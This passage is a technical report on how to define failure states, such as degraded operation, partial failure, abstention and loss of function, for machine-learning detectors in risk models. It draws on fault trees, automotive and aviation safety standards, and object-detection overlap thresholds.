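# Defining degraded and partial failure states for machine-learning components

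## Failure states in risk models and how a learned model fails

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often a technical system will cause harm and how bad the harm will be. Nuclear plants, spacecraft and aircraft all undergo it. The analyst breaks the system into components, lists a few possible states for each (a valve opens or stays shut, a pump runs or stops), assigns each state a probability, and combines the probabilities into an estimate for the whole system. A component is always in exactly one of its states, and each state has its own consequence.

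Machine learning fits this scheme poorly. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images may miss 2% of them on an ordinary day and 8% in heavy rain, but nothing inside the network switches from "working" to "failed" when the rain starts. An analyst who includes the network in a risk model has to define its states, and that choice can change the final figure severalfold.

### Fault trees, event trees and valves

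Analysts do most of the calculation with two diagrams. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends very small steps, in which the analyst writes down only the immediate causes of each event, then the immediate causes of those, and stops where failure data exist. The causes at the bottom are called basic events. Gates join the levels. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the event above, and if the causes' probabilities are small, the analyst can add them. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and if they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

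Suppose the top event is that a car with automatic braking does not brake for a pedestrian. This happens if the detector misses the pedestrian, with probability 0.02, or the brake actuator does not respond, with probability 0.0001. The OR gate gives a top-event probability of about 0.0201, nearly all of it from the detector.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and branches at each system that may succeed or fail until every path ends in an outcome. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car ten times a year, the car fails to brake 2% of the time, and the driver then reacts too late in 10% of those failures, the path to a collision has a frequency of 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year. Each probability is conditional on what has already happened along the path, so the 10% applies only to pedestrians that the detector missed, who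 may also be hard for a human to see. The probabilities at the branches usually come from fault trees. According to NASA, a risk assessment for the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of event sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

Both diagrams need events that either happen or do not. NASA concedes that a valve that opens partway is hard to model, because it can be open to any degree. Two states are still adequate for most valves, because the job has a natural threshold (either enough fluid flows or it does not), a shut valve has much the same effect downstream whatever jammed it, and there are thousands of similar valves from which to estimate how often they fail.

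*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) counts failures of motor-operated valves at US nuclear plants. Between 1998 and 2022, valves that operate no more than twenty times a year failed to open or close 686 times in 958,420 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which a component must perform its function. The failure probability per demand is therefore about 7 in 10,000. A valve that moves without a command is not responding to a demand, so for that failure the study uses a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* converts such plant data into probability distributions, which the US nuclear regulator uses in its own risk models.

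Even for valves, analysts had to decide whether to count degradation as failure. Up to 2015, the valve studies also included degraded valves, which had not failed outright but probably would have within a 24-hour mission. Since the 2016 update, they have included only "hard" failures.

### A fixed function with random inputs

The same command to the same valve may work in March and fail in May because a stem has corroded or a contact has worn. The analyst cannot see the corrosion or wear, and so treats the outcome as chance. Internal faults and ageing are the largest group of causes of failure in Ma's data.

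A trained network does not wear out. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from the observation that a network which has stopped learning is a fixed function, so identical images always produce identical answers. Its errors are therefore systematic, and running it again on the same image gives the engineer no new information. Adding a second copy of the network doesn't help either if both receive identical images. Two independent components that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million, but two copies of a network with that failure rate will fail together once in a thousand, as often as one copy alone.

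Chance enters through the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, though it is possible to estimate how often each kind arrives. The probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use is its operational profile, an idea that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces to Musa's work on conventional software in 1993. Let p(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

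P(failure) = Σ I(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The failure probability is the sum (for continuous inputs, the integral) of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the long-run share of demands on which it fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call this quantity the probability of misclassification per random input. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier it equals the generalisation error used in machine-learning textbooks, if every wrong answer counts as one and every right answer as zero. So the error rate on a test set estimates the failure probability only if the test set contains each kind of input in the same proportion as the operational profile.

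The table applies the formula to an invented pedestrian detector with four types of input. Every input contains a pedestrian, which the detector either finds or misses.

| Input type | Detector's answer | I(x) | p(x), city driving | p(x), rural winter driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, pedestrian in full view | right | 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Daylight, pedestrian half hidden by a parked car | wrong | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
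| Night, street lamps | right | 0 | 0.180 | 0.340 |
| Night, unlit road | wrong | 1 | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| **Failure probability per demand** | | | **0.020** | **0.160** |

The probabilities of the two input types that the detector gets wrong add up to 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020 in the city and 0.010 + 0.150 = 0.160 in the country. The failure probability is eight times as high in the country, even though the network, and therefore the column of zeros and ones, is the same. With everything else held equal, the collision frequency in the event tree rises from 0.02 to 0.16 a year. In practice, an input type such as "Night, unlit road" covers many different images, some of which the detector gets right, so a fraction between 0 and 1 replaces I(x) in each row.

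Changes of this kind can be expected to make a model less accurate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. When the rare cases become common, the error rate rises. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from one hospital's chest X-rays but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks, although the hospitals may have differed in more than their mix of patients.

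Recommended practice in civil aviation assigns probabilities to hardware failures in a fault tree but leaves out errors in conventional software, which developers are supposed to find and remove through a rigorous process. Pai departs from this practice in a fault tree for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The tree includes a basic event for malfunction of the learned sign detector, with a maximum probability of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. This event represents insufficient performance, for which safety standards have their own terms, rather than a broken part.

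The defence relies on the formula, because a long-run share of wrong answers is a probability whatever mechanism produces the answers. That argument seems sound, but Pai accepts two limits on it. Successive images from one camera resemble one another, so their errors are not independent. The probability also stays constant only while the operational profile does, which may not be long in a changing environment. Pai therefore uses the calculation to set requirements for the detector, and insists that engineers verify those requirements on realistic image sequences without assuming independence.

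### Four things that can go wrong with one detector

In a risk model, the terms "degraded", "partly failed", "unsure" and "down" have to stay distinct, although they are near-synonyms in everyday speech. The pedestrian detector can show all four conditions.

A degraded state is a condition lasting over many demands in which a model errs more often than normal but still works in part. For example, a detector that normally misses 2% of pedestrians might miss 8% during forty minutes of heavy rain. Most of its outputs during the rain are correct, and the start of the degraded state cannot be detected from any single output. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al., 1981) has a category of "marginal" faults, which degrade a system without making it unavailable, such as the loss of one of two redundant pumps. Hardware degradation of this kind is easier to identify because a mechanic can find the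 failed pump, whereas the detector has no failed part to find.

In a partial failure, a single output meets one requirement but misses another. For example, a detector might find a woman at the kerb but draw its box around only her head and shoulders, so the car's software places her too far away. The output detects her but doesn't locate her correctly. This can happen in bright sunshine with the detector in its normal state, much as a good valve can stick halfway. A miss rate of 8% means that the detector misses eight in every 100 pedestrians, not that each output is 8% wrong.

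Now suppose the sun is low and a monitor, a separate check on the network, withholds the output and asks the driver to take over. This is an abstention. Saria and Subbaswamy recommend checks that assess each output as it arrives and reject unreliable ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further, arguing that when a generative system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a human, the reliability engineer should record a success. As a general rule, this is too generous for a car, because a handover ten seconds before the crossing may well be a success, but one second before it the driver is hardly better off than after a miss. An abstention therefore needs its own branch in the event tree and should be judged by what follows on that branch.

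Finally, the detector's processor restarts and produces no output on any image for thirty seconds, which is a loss of function. This is easy to confuse with a missed pedestrian, since the car receives no warning in either case. Pai found that confusion in an earlier safety analysis of the runway system, which had equated a missing alert with loss of the alerting function, although an alert can fail to appear while the whole system is running. The difference matters for protection because a simple timer detects a stopped processor within a fraction of a second but cannot detect that a working one has classified a pedestrian as background.

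The four can also occur together. Rain, for example, tends to increase both partial failures and abstentions. An analyst who lists "normal, degraded, partly failed, abstained" as the detector's states is mixing lasting conditions with events that affect single outputs, so the probabilities in that list will not add up to one.

### Five tests for a state definition

A set of states is useful in a fault tree or an event tree if it passes five tests.

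The states must be mutually exclusive. "Night" and "rain" overlap, so the model counts failures on rainy nights twice. Splitting the hours into dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night fixes this. The states must also cover every case, but fog is neither clearly wet nor clearly dry. Foggy hours are likely to end up in "dry day" by default, and the pedestrians missed in fog will be counted there too. One remedy is to add a leftover state with a pessimistic probability. Vesely and colleagues do something similar for hardware by treating every unspecified way of failing as critical.

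Someone with the logs must be able to tell which state the component was in. This is possible if the state is defined by heavy rain, which a rain gauge can measure, but not if it is defined as "the network is confused", which no instrument can establish. The National Academies point out that a second learned model used to detect operating conditions will make errors of its own.

Failures grouped into one state should have roughly the same consequences. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with two amplifiers in parallel, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the model has a single "failed" state and assumes that any failure brings the system down, the estimated probability of system failure is 2 in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier running. Only the 5% that are short circuits are certain to disable the system, and they count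 another 5% of miscellaneous failures as equally bad, to be safe. Splitting the states this way lowers the estimated probability of a system failure from a single cause to 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the first estimate for the same hardware. A single "missed pedestrian" state for a detector would have the same problem, because it would group a miss at eighty metres with a miss at eight metres.

The last test is whether there is enough data to estimate each state's probability and, for a learned model, the probability of failure within that state. The valve data covered nearly a million demands. For the runway detector, Pai uses a deliberately pessimistic bound to calculate that at least 26,393 independent images are needed to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error. An analyst who wants that precision separately for wet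 nights and dry nights needs that many images of each. The last two tests therefore conflict, because defining states more finely makes the consequences within each state more uniform but leaves less data for each.

Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges in making AI systems reliable. Without one, the analyst has to decide which errors count as failures, what counts as one demand, what accuracy separates "normal" from "degraded", how finely to divide the operating conditions, and whether to use the model's own confidence to distinguish the states. The four-row example includes two of these choices without justifying them. Missed pedestrians count as failures but false alarms do not, and each pedestrian counts as one image, although a real camera captures dozens of images of the same person before the car arrives.

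## How safety standards define insufficient performance

Several standards and draft standards apply to learned detectors in cars and aircraft. Most have a term for insufficient performance but rarely set a numerical threshold for it. Car makers have to set their own, while aviation regulators publish maximum probabilities for harmful events on an aircraft and leave developers to work out what those mean for a model.

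### From heavy rain to a collision

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. A pedestrian detector can cause an accident without any such fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers accidents of this kind. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms, including AI-based ones, to interpret the vehicle's surroundings.

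ISO describes the route to an accident as a chain of causes. It starts with a triggering condition, such as heavy rain at dusk, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency that was already present. This is either an insufficiency of specification (the design omitted an uncommon road sign) or a performance insufficiency (the camera's range is too short). The result in a single element of the car, such as the detector, is an output insufficiency. For example, the detector returns no box for a woman standing at the kerb. That output, alone or together with poor outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, such as failing to brake. Harm follows only if the woman steps out and nobody regains control in time.

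In ISO's example, a car on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is, for instance, the low accuracy of the car's perception.

None of the links in this chain is a state in the sense required for a risk model. A degraded state begins and ends, but a performance insufficiency is permanent. A detector that performs poorly in heavy rain has the same limitation on a dry day. The closest equivalent to a degraded state is the period when a triggering condition holds. An output insufficiency belongs to a single output, and the term covers both a complete miss and a partial failure, such as a box around only a person's head and shoulders. An analyst also cannot use a list of insufficiencies as a list of states, because a detector may have dozens at once. Triggering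 conditions overlap too (it can be raining and dark), and ISO allows for several that build up gradually.

### An insufficiency without an accuracy level

ISO defines a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A limitation also qualifies if it leaves the car unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, as when a cabin camera does not notice that the driver has fallen asleep. The definition sets no minimum accuracy. Until engineers have established that a limitation can contribute to a hazard, they may call it only a "potential" insufficiency.

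The same network can therefore have a performance insufficiency in one car and none in another. Suppose a camera-based detector misses 8% of pedestrians in heavy rain. If the car brakes on the camera's evidence alone, this limitation leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If radar can also trigger the brakes and catches every pedestrian the camera misses, the camera's limitation contributes to no hazard and is not an insufficiency. If the radar sometimes misses the same people, each sensor has a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which is hazardous only in combination with the other. It makes sense for a safety standard to judge a component by its effect on the car, but because the detector's miss rate is 8% in all three cases, nobody can tell from its test results alone whether its performance is insufficient.

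Numerical criteria apply at the level of the whole vehicle. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk and can be qualitative or quantitative. ISO's quantitative example is one accident per X kilometres, based on traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that supports the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during Y hours of driving. ISO does not give values for X or Y. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the figures depend on a judgement about what society will tolerate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the principles that manufacturers use to make that judgement, including that the new function should be at least as safe as whatever it replaces and that the risk should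 be as low as is reasonably practicable.

A hazard can require further assessment under ISO 21448 even if ISO 26262 imposes no special safety requirements for it. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. ISO 26262 rates such an event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control the outcome. In this case the ratings are low enough that ordinary quality management suffices. Under ISO 21448 the same event needs an assessment of the remaining risk, however rarely the situation arises, because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

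ISO 21448 defines one state, the minimal risk condition, but it applies to the vehicle. This state reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip, such as standing on the hard shoulder with its warning lights on, and corresponds to the "safe state" in ISO 26262. The vehicle reaches it through a fallback, in which the driver or the automation responds to a failure or to a detected insufficiency. At Level 3 of driving automation, a person who is ready to take over performs the fallback, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system does. The vehicle's state can differ from the detector's. A car may stop on the hard shoulder because it is about to leave its operational design domain while the detector is in its normal state, or drive on at full speed for an hour with the detector in a degraded state because the degradation has not been detected. A risk model therefore needs fallback as a separate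 branch of the event tree.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification that extends both car standards to AI elements. According to *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), it defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors, whether faults or functional insufficiencies cause them. Safety here means freedom from physical injury, as in ISO 26262.

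Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a cause-and-effect chain for AI errors, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. Mickle and Nelson name three causes of functional insufficiency in an AI model: the data, the design and the specification of requirements. An analysis under ISO 21448 might trace a missed pedestrian in the rain to limited perception. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers also ask whether the training set contained too few rainy images, whether the training procedure reduced accuracy on rare cases or whether nobody specified how the detector should perform in rain. They then know what to repair, but a risk analyst still needs to know how often it rains to estimate the probability of failure.

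Classifying errors by safety impact distinguishes errors that count equally in an accuracy score such as average error size. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned model that estimates how full a car's battery is. They pay particular attention to estimates that are too low, which they associate with the worst hazard, a battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment. An estimate five percentage points too low could let a charger continue after the battery is full, whereas one five points too high is more likely to leave the driver short of range. They also add a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. They warn that some safety requirements still apply to the model unless the monitor can intervene in all of the model's failure modes.

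Clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. ISO does not set universal requirements for an acceptably low level of risk, on the grounds that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. Each project has to design its own thresholds and defend them in an assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that the system is safe. Mickle and Nelson give the example of a requirement that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row be below one in a million per hour. A single missed frame does not violate this requirement. Because the inputs are so varied, engineers may be unable to calculate the probability. They then replace the requirement with one they can test, that no such double miss occurs in a set number of hours, and add a qualitative requirement that the test include sufficiently different types of pedestrian.

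*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that those two standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems. If that is right, none of the three standards covers the step an analyst most needs, which is converting accidents per kilometre into errors per demand.

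Engineers who fill the gap with their own judgement can set very different limits on the same errors. Abbaspour and colleagues, for example, describe a module that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. They require it to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% requirement would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the hourly limit would permit only one.

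The thresholds that Abbaspour and colleagues propose for degraded operation raise a similar difficulty. When confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and slow down in a controlled way. When it stays below 0.75 for more than a tenth of a second, the car enters a "Degraded Safe Mode" with a lower maximum speed and another alert. Both thresholds seem to apply to the same score. If so, any car below 0.75 is also below 0.80, and an analyst who treated the two responses as separate states would count some of the same time twice. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the numbers only as a proof of concept. They would raise the thresholds, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, if tests showed more undesired events than the vehicle's risk target, such as one per million kilometres. This seems the right order, because the risk target then determines the threshold.

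### A stop sign in 95% of frames

BSI, the British standards body, has published a fuller example. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector from the vehicle's safety analysis to its final tests, focusing on stop signs.

The vehicle analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins publishes neither figure, but if the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200, the permitted probability is 1/200, or 0.005. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the system architect then decides in how many of them the detector must find the sign for the car to respond safely. The car's maximum speed and its braking on a bad road determine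 the distance at which the detector must find the sign. The first safety requirement is therefore that the detector must find stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.

Hawkins does not show the arithmetic behind the 95%, and meeting that figure does not guarantee the permitted probability unless we also assume something about how the missed frames are distributed. The car may find every sign if the missed frames are scattered, but if they all belong to the same few signs, and each sign fills the same number of frames, it could miss one sign in twenty entirely, which is ten times the 0.005 in the invented figures above.

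In at least 99% of frames without a stop sign, the detector must not report one, since an unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. This threshold turns a continuous error into a pass or fail, so a sign placed 1.1 metres off passes and one placed 1.3 metres off fails, although the two outputs are almost equally good.

The developers cannot measure metres directly in an image, so they compare the detector's box with the true one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. They combine this measure with precision, the share of reported signs that are real, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. The combined score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1, and Hawkins requires at least 0.90. This threshold is an acceptable trade-off between the three original requirements,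 and the developers have to justify it by showing that a detector that reaches it also satisfies each of them.

A single score is convenient for training but loses information that a risk model needs. Two detectors can both score 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other reports more false ones, and these errors lead to different accidents. When choosing between candidate models, Hawkins weighs the effect of a missed sign on the vehicle against that of a false one. An analyst would still need the two error rates separately.

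The detector must score at least 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. To test it in fog, the developers added artificial haze to images, and the chosen model stayed above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If an AI component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to tell the designers of the wider system. An analyst could use such a finding to define a degraded state that begins at the haze level where the score drops below 0.90. The car would also need a way to measure haze on the road, and the developers would need evidence that artificial haze affects the detector in the same way as real fog.

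These definitions may change. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and plans to replace the single document with a series. It registered a new project in October for the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts. The German standards body lists a planned ISO report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, on which work began in June 2026.

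*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that ANSI/UL 4600, another standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. For example, a developer who claims that a detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians would have to support both the figure and the view that 2% is safe enough. According to the review, the standard also identifies problems specific to deep neural networks, such as their vulnerability to inputs that an attacker has altered, but the limitations of these networks are too varied for the existing standards to cover fully.

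### Why aircraft software has no failure probability

Aviation regulators classify harmful events on an aircraft by severity and publish a maximum average probability for each class. Pai, whose runway-sign detector appeared in the previous section, calls these limits quantitative safety objectives. A minor event, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur on average no more than once per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide each limit among the systems and parts that could cause the event, then verify that the hardware meets its share.

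Engineers assign conventional software a development assurance level instead of a share of the allowed failure probability. The level is based on the same severity classes, and a more severe effect calls for a more rigorous development process. Engineers cannot convert a level, such as level C, into a number of failures per million hours. Pai explains that the guidelines leave out failure probabilities on purpose. This suits code written by people because an error is present on every flight until someone corrects it, so finding it is more useful than estimating how often it will cause a failure.

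A neural network undermines that approach in several ways. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights in a network as they can to lines of code. A standard check on software tests measures how much of the code they run, but every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. An error in a network may also have no specific line to correct. Developers normally fix a known error in conventional code, or at least record it as an open problem, but they may put a detector into service knowing that it will miss a small share of signs and not knowing which ones. Somebody then has to decide how large a share is acceptable.

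Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level for a learned component's development process and a share of the quantitative safety objective for its performance. His method converts that share into a maximum miss rate per image, and this limit depends on how one counts demands.

For the frozen networks that regulators now consider, Pai's account, in which chance enters only through the inputs, is more convincing than the view that probabilities are needed because the model itself is random. Some people in the field hold that second view. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group on AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

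### European guidance and the draft aviation standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Its central idea is learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and copes with new inputs. EASA does not set that level. Applicants choose suitable metrics, test the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and provide a numerical generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on unseen inputs than on the data already used.

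EASA will also initially accept only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and it excludes machine-learning components at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding. An applicant cannot justify a lower level by arguing that the model is only a small part of a larger system. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency began turning its approach into formal rules in November 2025, with a second proposal due in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal also covers unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels.

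The US Federal Aviation Administration works from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Its assurance level is D rather than the higher C because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company and the agency agreed on what evidence would show the network was acceptable, including tests of accuracy and reliability. The resulting criterion applies to one product, and other developers may not be able to reuse it.

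SAE International, a US engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are preparing a shared standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. They set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. The committee presented its seventh draft in August 2025 in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), while still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, although EUROCAE's web page listed a target of 31 December 2026.

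The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Developers may not use the draft if the safety analysis calls for an assurance level above C. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", with no degraded category in between. Because it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, "correct" seems to mean that the model's errors stay within an accepted limit. In Pai's mathematics, by contrast, a model is correct only if it gives the right answer to every possible input. A model qualified under the draft can therefore have a failure probability well above zero, and an analyst still needs to know that probability.

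The table compares the documents, with Hawkins's example included because it contains actual thresholds.

| Document | Term | Binary or graded? | Is a number required? | Who sets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Performance insufficiency | Binary: a limitation contributes to hazardous behaviour or it does not | No; the vehicle's acceptance criterion can be qualitative | Manufacturer, for the whole vehicle |
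| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI error; functional insufficiency of an AI model | Errors classified by safety impact | Depends on the project; the document sets no general accuracy level | Developer, with a justification |
| Hawkins's stop-sign example | Failure to meet a safety requirement | Binary, after a cut in a continuous measure | Yes: 95% of frames, 1.2 metres, mean average precision of 0.90 | Safety engineers and system architect |
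| ANSI/UL 4600 | Safety claim | The developer has justified the claim or has not | Depends on the claim | Developer, with a justification |
| Conventional aviation software guidelines | Development error | Errors are binary; the rigour of the process is graded | No failure probability | Regulators link the required rigour to severity |
| EASA concept paper | Specified level of performance | Binary, against the chosen level | Yes: performance metrics and a generalisation bound | Applicant, subject to EASA's approval |
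| ARP6983/ED-324, draft 7 | "Correct" or "incorrect" model | Binary | Yes: performance thresholds and accepted error | Developer, through system-level requirements |

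## Which model errors count as failures

To count a detector's failures, engineers first have to mark each output as right or wrong. This is easy for an image classifier, because the name it gives an object either matches the label or does not. A detector draws boxes, and its box almost never exactly matches the one a human annotator drew, so engineers need a rule for how far off a box may be. Most rules set a minimum overlap between the two boxes, while others depend on whether the error could lead to a collision.

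### The overlap threshold

The overlap score from Hawkins's stop-sign example, the shared area divided by the total area, is usually called intersection over union (IoU). It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a woman at the kerb fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. The detector's box has the right width but covers only her top 60 pixels, leaving out her legs. The boxes share 40 × 60 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 40 × 100 = 4,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector has found her if the required overlap is 0.5 but missed her if it is 0.7.

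At a threshold of 0.7, the same box also counts as a false alarm. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes a procedure for pedestrian detection that takes the detector's boxes in order of confidence and matches each to the true box it overlaps most, provided the overlap reaches the threshold. An unmatched detector box is a false alarm, and an unmatched true box is a miss. One badly drawn box therefore produces two errors, even though the detector reported one person and one person was there.

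The overlap threshold is largely a matter of convention. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that most applications use 0.5, but it uses 0.7 in its own test of a camera-based aircraft landing system, because safety there depends on accurate location. For cars, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses 0.5 and notes that KITTI, a public benchmark, requires 0.7. Another benchmark, nuScenes, uses the distance between the centres of the boxes instead of their overlap.

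The required overlap can greatly change a detector's measured miss rate. *GeoPillars* (Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) trained seven car detectors on simulated scans from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and tested them on 313,179 simulated cars. At a required overlap of 0.5, the detectors missed between 3.5% and 5.6% of the cars. At 0.7, the paper's own design missed 14.2% and a version of a standard detector called CenterPoint missed 22.7%, both about four times as high as at 0.5. In the earlier event tree for a pedestrian stepping into the road, raising the miss rate from 3.5% to 14.2% would raise the estimated collision frequency from 0.035 to 0.142 a year, with no change in the detector.

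The setting can also change which model scores higher. Of two CenterPoint versions, one had the higher average precision at 0.5 and the other at 0.7. The miss rates are probably too low, because the test scans closely resembled the training scans and any box with a confidence of at least 0.05 could count as a detection.

The effect is smaller where most boxes are either very good or absent. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) used real images from roadside cameras. The detector missed 223 of 7,579 vehicles outright, and the researchers rejected another 244 detections for too little overlap. Counting those as misses raises the miss rate from 2.9% to 6.2%. In *Simulation-Based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, Patel and Jung (2025) tested three detectors on a simulated motorway scenario designed around ISO 21448.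 The detectors missed about half the cars when the required overlap was 0.3 and about two thirds when it was 0.5.

The true boxes are not entirely reliable either. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated images from widely used datasets and found objects missing from the original labels. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, a detector that finds them is scored as raising a false alarm, while one that misses them receives no penalty.

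### Equal overlap, unequal danger

Now suppose the detector draws a box of the right size around the woman but 10 pixels too far to the left. This box and the correct one share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is again 0.6, and any overlap threshold will treat this box the same as the one that leaves out her legs. If she is 1.7 metres tall, the shifted box moves her about 17 centimetres sideways. The box that leaves out her legs is much more dangerous. If the car's software works out her distance from the bottom edge of that box, and the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, it will place her almost twice as far away as she is.

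Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, make the same point with two boxes around a truck that have equal overlap, although only one places the truck too far away. Their alternative score is higher when a box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. In simulated driving, the correlation with collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the standard nuScenes score and 0.925 for the nuScenes score combined with their own. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a similar pass-or-fail rule, in which a box does not count as a detection if its nearest surface is more than a set margin farther away than the object's.

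In aviation, too, larger errors are not always more harmful. In tests of a vision system that steers a taxiing aircraft, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that some large errors did no harm, while some small ones grew into a failure of the whole system.

### Errors that change the car's decision

In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye go further and connect perception errors to collisions, which are the failures in "mean time between failures" (MTBF). They first divide errors into Type I, which overstate the danger, and Type II, which understate it. For example, a detector makes a Type I error when it reports a car that does not exist or places a real one too close, and a Type II error when it misses a car or places it too far away.

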